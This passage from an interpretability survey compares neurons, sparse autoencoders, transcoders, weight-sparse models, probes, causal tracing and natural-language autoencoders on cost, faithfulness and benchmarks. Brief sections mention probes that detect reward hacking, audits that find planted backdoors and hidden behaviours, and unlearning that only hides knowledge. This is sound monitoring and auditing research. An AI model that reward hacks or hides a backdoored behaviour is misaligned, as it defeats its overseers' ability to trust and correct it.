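| Most important for subject-verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Most important for classifying biographies | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The biographies come from an experiment that provides the strongest evidence that learned features are useful in practice. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found 67 features that influenced the classifier, examined them, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and brief retraining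 raised it to 93.1%. A classifier trained on balanced biographies reached 93.0%.

The researchers tried the same method with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced biographies to choose 55 neurons to ablate, accuracy reached only 75.5%. The result with features is better evidence of interpretability than a rating, because someone who misread the features would have removed the wrong ones.

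The evidence for transcoders is more indirect. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 autoencoder features, but they did not rate neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder with neurons, setting every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and trying a range of thresholds. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on all the measures of interpretability and of how well they reproduced the model.

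### What counts as a neuron

These results look less decisive given what each study compared its features against. In a footnote, Marks and colleagues define a neuron as any single entry of an internal vector, whether or not a nonlinear function acts on it. Their "neurons" were entries of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP blocks' outputs, none of which has a privileged basis.

| Study | What it compared with learned features | Result |
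|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Hidden activations of a one-layer model | Features far more readable |
| Marks and colleagues | Entries of the stream and of block outputs | Features more readable, with smaller circuits |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Neurons with activations above a threshold | Features better on all measures |
| Arora and colleagues | All hidden activations in the MLP blocks | Circuits of about the same size |

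Arora and colleagues point out that the Anthropic study left out the simplest comparison, which is to keep the tracing method and replace the transcoder features with neurons. An activation threshold also puts neurons at a disadvantage. All the neurons together reproduce the model perfectly, so every error in the neuron baseline comes from the threshold. If the neurons are gated, the threshold also removes all their negative activations. The search for neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B also showed that activation is a poor guide to importance.

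The choice of baseline is not the whole explanation, because the one-layer study also used hidden activations, though in a tiny model. Arora and colleagues compared circuit sizes, but a small circuit can consist of units that nobody understands. A blind rating of hidden activations and learned features from the same recent model would be more informative than any of these comparisons. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expect graphs of raw neurons to give "plenty of interesting insights".

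### Training cost and error

Unlike neurons, which are already part of the model, learned features have to be trained. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,844 hours, or 160 days. A large laboratory can easily do this, and only has to do it once for a finished model. The training time matters more to someone studying how a model changes as it is trained, because the features may need retraining at every stage.

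The more serious drawback is reconstruction error. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M missed 1 to 15% of the variance in the vectors they rebuilt. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. When the CLT replaced all of that model's MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

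In an attribution graph, the errors appear as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. An explanation would be most useful for unusual prompts like this, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

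Adding the errors back makes the local replacement model's output match the original model's, but the two models may still compute it differently. The researchers perturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

CLTs can also skip steps in the model's computation, because a single feature can write to several layers. The same property makes their graphs short. Suppose one neuron responds to "Dallas" and writes "Texas" to the stream, and a later neuron reads "Texas" and writes "Austin". A CLT could imitate both with a single feature that reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas" at one layer and "Austin" at the next. One active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two, so training may favour the version without the intermediate step. *Cross layer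 transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows this in a small Boolean model whose true circuit was known, and presents preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

Like the neuron tracing methods, attribution graphs do not explain attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model found that word by matching "Aunt".

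### Splitting and absorption

Learned features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also became narrower as the CLT grew, which researchers call feature splitting. The number of features for a concept therefore depends partly on the dictionary size that researchers choose.

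A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover. For example, a feature for American cities may fail to activate for New York and Los Angeles. The penalty on activity encourages this. Suppose the directions for "American city" and "New York" are at right angles, and a text about New York contains both with strength 1. Two separate features need activations that add up to 2, while a single New York feature that points along the sum of the two directions needs an activation of only 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general feature stays at zero for New York. Anyone who used the general feature to detect American cities would miss texts about New York.

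Anthropic's researchers worked around splitting by grouping related features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information. Neurons need grouping too, as with the six neurons for words after "an". But the model's training determined how the work is divided among those neurons, whereas the division among learned features comes partly from the method used to find them.

### Models trained to have few connections

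One can also train a model that is easier to read, instead of translating a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

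The researchers trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average error at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They used training to choose which units to keep and set the others to their average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction error.

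The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which mark the model predicts next.

A circuit for closing brackets led to a more impressive test, in which the researchers used it to predict an error in models they had not taken apart. The model has to write one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a list inside another list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. In a text of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. In a text of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model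 should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a competitive model, and they have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

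Each of these circuits explains one task. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses language models to test whether single weights make sense across all the training text.

### Readable circuits the model may not use

A replication from the Anthropic Fellows program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. It mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But the search for the smallest circuit can find one that does not match what the full model does.

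A small, accurate circuit is not proof of a mechanism, and the clearest evidence comes from a nonsense task. The model normally completes "when Leo was at the store," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". A search for a circuit that instead answers "is" for male names and "when" for female ones found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this task. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the size of a circuit is still somewhat informative.

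Some nodes also changed roles. One was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the circuit. In another case, the full model's attention head attended to the name, while the circuit's head attended equally to every word.

The author then tested whether circuits generalise as the model does, using sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun that does not fit the second name, without using the first. Of 100 searches, 77 found an accurate circuit. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

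These results are evidence against the search method rather than against training with few connections. The replication also set unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The author chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit is harder to dismiss because a prediction based on it held in the complete model.

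In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on splitting models' weights into components suspects a similar problem in the recent work on neurons, but has not checked. When someone ablates many units at once, the remaining few can give the right answer because the errors happen to cancel. The commenter suggests ablating random subsets, or subsets chosen to make the circuit fail. Arora and colleagues' circuits are probably less vulnerable, because the team ranked neurons by attribution and did not search for the combination with the best score. The post's author expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for much the same reason, but both expectations still need to be tested.

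### The options side by side

The circuit sizes below come from different tasks and models, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| | Neurons | SAE features | Transcoder features | Weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No extra training | About 2 billion tokens per autoencoder for Pythia-70M | 210 to 3,844 processor hours for Gemma 2 CLTs | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally able dense model |
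| Exactness | Exact | 1 to 15% of variance missing in Pythia-70M | Error of 11.5 to 21.7% in Anthropic's largest CLTs | Exact for the sparse model, approximate for a dense model linked to it |
| Size of circuit | About 200 for verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B | Under 100 for most of verb agreement in Pythia-70M | 55 nodes for one acronym, after pruning | 12 nodes for closing a string |
| Known failures | Several neurons per concept, and some neurons with unrelated uses | Splitting, absorption and unexplained error | The same, plus skipped steps | Small models only, and searches that find circuits the model does not use |

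## Comparison with probes, patching and other ways of locating functions

Researchers use neuron tools to work out what a single neuron does. With many other methods, they start with a behaviour or a concept and search the model for the part that handles it, which may be a layer, a link between two blocks, an attention head or a direction in the residual stream. The methods also differ in what a researcher must supply, from a pair of prompts to thousands of labelled examples.

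### Causal tracing

Activation patching, which swaps in an activation from another prompt, works on whole vectors as well as on single neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a variant called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It looks for the layer and token position where a model recalls a fact, in three steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and record the residual stream at every layer and position.
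2. Add random noise to the token vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The noise hides which building the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one recorded vector put back, and measure how much of the probability returns.

If the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 80% to 5%, and restoring one vector brings it back to 45%, that vector's effect is 40 percentage points. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so mapping an eight-token prompt takes 384 runs, one for each layer at each token. Testing each of the model's 307,200 neurons at each token would take almost 2.5 million runs.

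Across many facts, the effects were largest in the middle layers at the last token of the name and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. At the name's last token, most of the effect came from MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks retrieve facts about a name once the model has processed all of it, and they edited facts by changing the weights of one such block.

The edits often worked, but tracing turned out to be a poor guide to where to make them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for individual facts and found that the size of a layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well an edit in that layer would work. Other layers were often as good or better. These results are compatible because tracing finds vectors that carry enough information to bring the answer back, while an edit can work wherever new information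 overrides the old. Models also recall facts along several paths, according to Shone and Dunlap, so the layer with the largest effect need not control all of them. Similarly, a high attribution is a reason to test a neuron, but does not make it the best one to edit.

### Links between blocks

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for the links that carry information between parts of a model. Causal tracing does not show these links. ACDC treats attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and draws an edge wherever one node's output can reach a later node's input. Starting from the model's output and working backwards, it replaces the value each edge carries with the value it carried on an altered prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the original output by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge;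 otherwise it keeps it.

In one test of ACDC, GPT-2 small had to complete a span of years in a sentence with a year later than the first. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC needs only a set of matched prompts and a threshold, but it is slow on large models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, which form more than 500,000 pairs, and each pair needs its own run. The result also depends on the order of the search. If two heads can perform the same function, ACDC may delete the one it tests first and then have to keep the other.

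Arora and colleagues group ACDC with methods that use coarse components. ACDC can show that a certain attention head feeds the MLP block in layer 18, but not which of that block's 14,336 neurons use the information. Neuron attribution can then identify those neurons. However, ACDC also covers attention heads, which neuron circuit analyses usually treat as fixed.

### Looking inside attention heads

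At each token, an attention head scores the earlier tokens to determine how much to take from each, and it copies information from the ones with high scores. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for inspecting both the scoring and the copying. Like a neuron browser, it shows the texts on which a head is most active. It can also split a score into pairs of learned features, one at the token that attends and one at the token that receives the attention, a step that neuron tracing leaves out.

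Attention heads are harder to interpret than neurons. A neuron has one activation per token and one write vector, whereas a head has about 500,000 scores on a text of 1,000 tokens and can write in many directions. The researchers found that one early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku has three unrelated functions: it links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", links the pieces of long words, and links each line break to the previous one. After identifying the first function, they typed in different years and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the example texts nor the attributions had revealed.

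Another head seems to detect the odd one out in a list. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and said that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This happens because a country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors in the residual stream (a cosine of 0.17), but the head's weights turn this similarity into a strong mismatch (−0.47), which lowers the attention scores for those cities.

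On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, so the word itself does not explain the attention. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the odd-one-out account predicts. But when "Ivory Coast" was replaced with each of 51 other African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so the account leaves much of the original 0.87 unexplained.

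Methods that start from a narrow task can miss a component's general function. Earlier work found an attention head that picks the answer to multiple-choice questions. But none of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions, and its general function seems to be finding the part of the context that the model is about to repeat. Patching on multiple-choice questions would correctly show that the head matters, but suggest a misleading name for it.

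Readers can try the tool without installing it. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced Neuronpedia pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for a concept in a whole layer at once. Given a vector x from that layer, it estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c·x + b)))

Training on labelled examples sets the vector c and the constant b. The sparse probes are restricted to a few neurons, but an ordinary probe can use every entry, so it can find a concept that the model spreads over thousands of neurons. Once trained, it takes one dot product per token, which makes it suitable for monitoring a model in use. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that run in real time and at scale to detect reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns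 its reward by cheating instead of doing the task.

Labeling the examples takes the most effort, and the labels are also the method's main weakness. If all the doctors in the training examples mention their patients and nobody else does, the probe may learn to detect the word "patients". Examples that differ only in the user's job would prevent this. But even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the layer. To test whether later layers use it, a researcher has to change the activations along c and see whether the output changes.

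A probe also does not show which components wrote the information. One way to find candidates is to calculate the dot product c·w of the probe's direction c and the write vector w of each earlier neuron. Feucht and colleagues used a similar method to look for neurons that write to the directions of a sum. Neurons with a large c·w push along the probe's direction when they fire, and ablation can show which of them matter.

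### Putting an activation into words

A probe detects only what someone thought to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs no list of concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a single residual stream vector h and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. If ĥ is the rebuilt vector and h̄ is the average one, the measure of success is

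1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The score is 0 if the second model always predicts the average vector, and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. Both models first train on summaries of the preceding text, which typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training, which uses reinforcement learning, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person, so the two models could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

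In one case, the descriptions helped find a fault in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the model switched languages, the descriptions mentioned Russian and suggested that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong evidence because a search of the training data could have turned up no such examples.

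The descriptions also often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a work that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses. To test one, they took the description from the end of a line of verse, where Claude was apparently planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the vector, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time.

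An NLA describes everything it can detect in a vector at one layer, so it covers much more at once than a single neuron does. But the description does not show which neurons or heads put the information there, or which later ones use it. An NLA also requires training two large models for each model under study, though the researchers have released trained ones for several open models.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

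Papers usually test these methods on different tasks, which makes the methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with two tracks. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include naming the right person, arithmetic, and school science questions. All the tests swap in activations from matched prompts, which are values the components really produce, unlike the noise in causal tracing.

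The first track compares ways of finding circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. Each method ranks the edges or nodes, and the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. One of its two scores is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect value of 1, so lower is better. A method with a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size would score 0.1.

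| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real swaps, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

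Integrated gradients on edges did best overall. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly, probably because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges, including useless ones.

Surprisingly, real swaps did much worse than estimates on Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because swaps are slow, which forced them to use fewer examples. Swapping one edge at a time also misses the effects of changing several together, but so do the estimates. The result shows that an exact measurement on too few prompts can be less accurate than an approximate one on many, not that approximations are better than experiments. Arora and colleagues report that RelP, which came later, is the best-performing attribution method on this benchmark, though its average error only tied with that of one version of attribution patching.

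The second track is about finding where a model holds a particular piece of information. For example, the answer to a multiple-choice question has a position in the list and a letter. Suppose the right answer to one question is fourth, with the letter D, and the right answer to another is second, with the letter R. Swapping only the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer B, the first question's second letter. Swapping only the letter should make it answer R.

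Methods differ in what they swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions and swaps the vector's components along them. Another method learns which of the vector's entries to swap, and a third learns which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the predicted answer after each type of swap, averaged over layers.

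| Information swapped | DAS | Chosen entries | Chosen SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74% | 69% | 55% | 47% |
| Letter of the right answer, science questions | 88% | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Continent of a city | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Whether to carry a one, addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS performs best here, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the right answers. SAE features did worse on average than ordinary entries in every comparison, so being trained for interpretability does not make them better than ordinary entries for locating a known piece of information. Mueller and colleagues call these entries neurons, but they use the word for any entry of any internal vector. Most of the entries in these tests belong to the residual stream, so the result is not about MLP neurons.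 It is also not about readability, because the method may choose many entries that mean nothing individually.

No method found a convincing "carry the one" signal, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. The model may not add by carrying. The addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B track sums modulo different numbers, which requires no carrying step.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on later entries. In the circuit track, combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects helped. In the other track, nonlinear transformations of the vector brought large improvements. These could reveal information that linear directions miss. But a more flexible transformation can also compute more of the result itself, so a higher score may be weaker evidence of how the model holds the information.

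### A test on safety tasks

These benchmark results don't show whether MLP neurons are useful in practice. The most direct test is the second part of Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on the neurons' top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. Neither method used labelled examples of the target behaviour.

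| Task | How the chosen neurons did |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering the model | About as well as trained methods |
| Auditing finetuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |

The detection result suggests that a team with labelled examples should probably train a probe or another classifier. Neurons are more useful when a concern is new and nobody has collected examples yet, or for finding examples to label. The steering result is more favourable to neurons, since a neuron's write vector needs no extra training and did about as well as trained vectors.

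Someone first has to fit the J-lens and describe the neurons. This work does not grow with the number of concepts, whereas a probe needs new labels for each one.

For the audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a fault, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger). Finetuning mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, so a description of the original neuron is still informative about the finetuned one. The approach requires the original model, so it suits developers and users of open models better than outsiders who can see only the final version.

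NLAs are another approach. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in a test with one deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents with an NLA found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools, and could find it without seeing the training data. The two studies used different models and tests, so they do not show which approach is better.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. Questioning the model alone could not easily distinguish hiding from removal.

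### Where does a model store that a user is a doctor?

This question has several parts, and no single tool answers them all. The model's general knowledge about doctors is in its weights, but the information that this user is a doctor exists only in the activations for this conversation.

A researcher could start with pairs of conversations that are identical except that the user says "I'm a doctor" in one and "I'm a baker" in the other. In both, the user then asks about a drug that is dangerous for people with kidney failure. As a simple output measure, the researcher could take the score of "renal" minus the score of "kidney", guessing that the model uses the technical word more readily with doctors.

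| Part of the question | Tool | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model register the user's job, if nobody thought to look for it? | NLA | A trained NLA for this model |
| Which layers contain the information? | Linear probe | Labelled conversations |
| At which layers and positions does the answer depend on it? | Activation patching | Matched pairs and an output measure |
| Which heads move it towards the answer? | ACDC, then HeadVis | The same pairs, and learned features to explain the attention |
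| Which neurons write it or act on it? | RelP, then top examples, the J-lens and ablation | The same pairs and the model's weights |

Suppose the probe works from layer 5 onwards, and swapping the residual stream between the two conversations changes the choice of word when done at "doctor" before layer 12 or at the last token after layer 18. Attention heads in layers 12 to 18 must then be moving the information from "doctor" to the last token, so those are the heads to open in HeadVis. RelP can rank the neurons at "doctor" before layer 12, which may write the user's job to the residual stream, and the neurons at the last token after layer 18, which may use that information to make "renal" more likely.

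RelP will miss any neuron whose only role is to make a head attend to "doctor". Swapping the activations of groups of neurons between the two conversations, while letting attention change, would find these neurons.

Another useful test is a pair of conversations in which the user says "My sister is a doctor" in one and "My sister is a baker" in the other. If the probe and the neurons respond just as strongly to this pair, they detect the mention of a doctor, and the researcher still has to find where the model represents who the doctor is.
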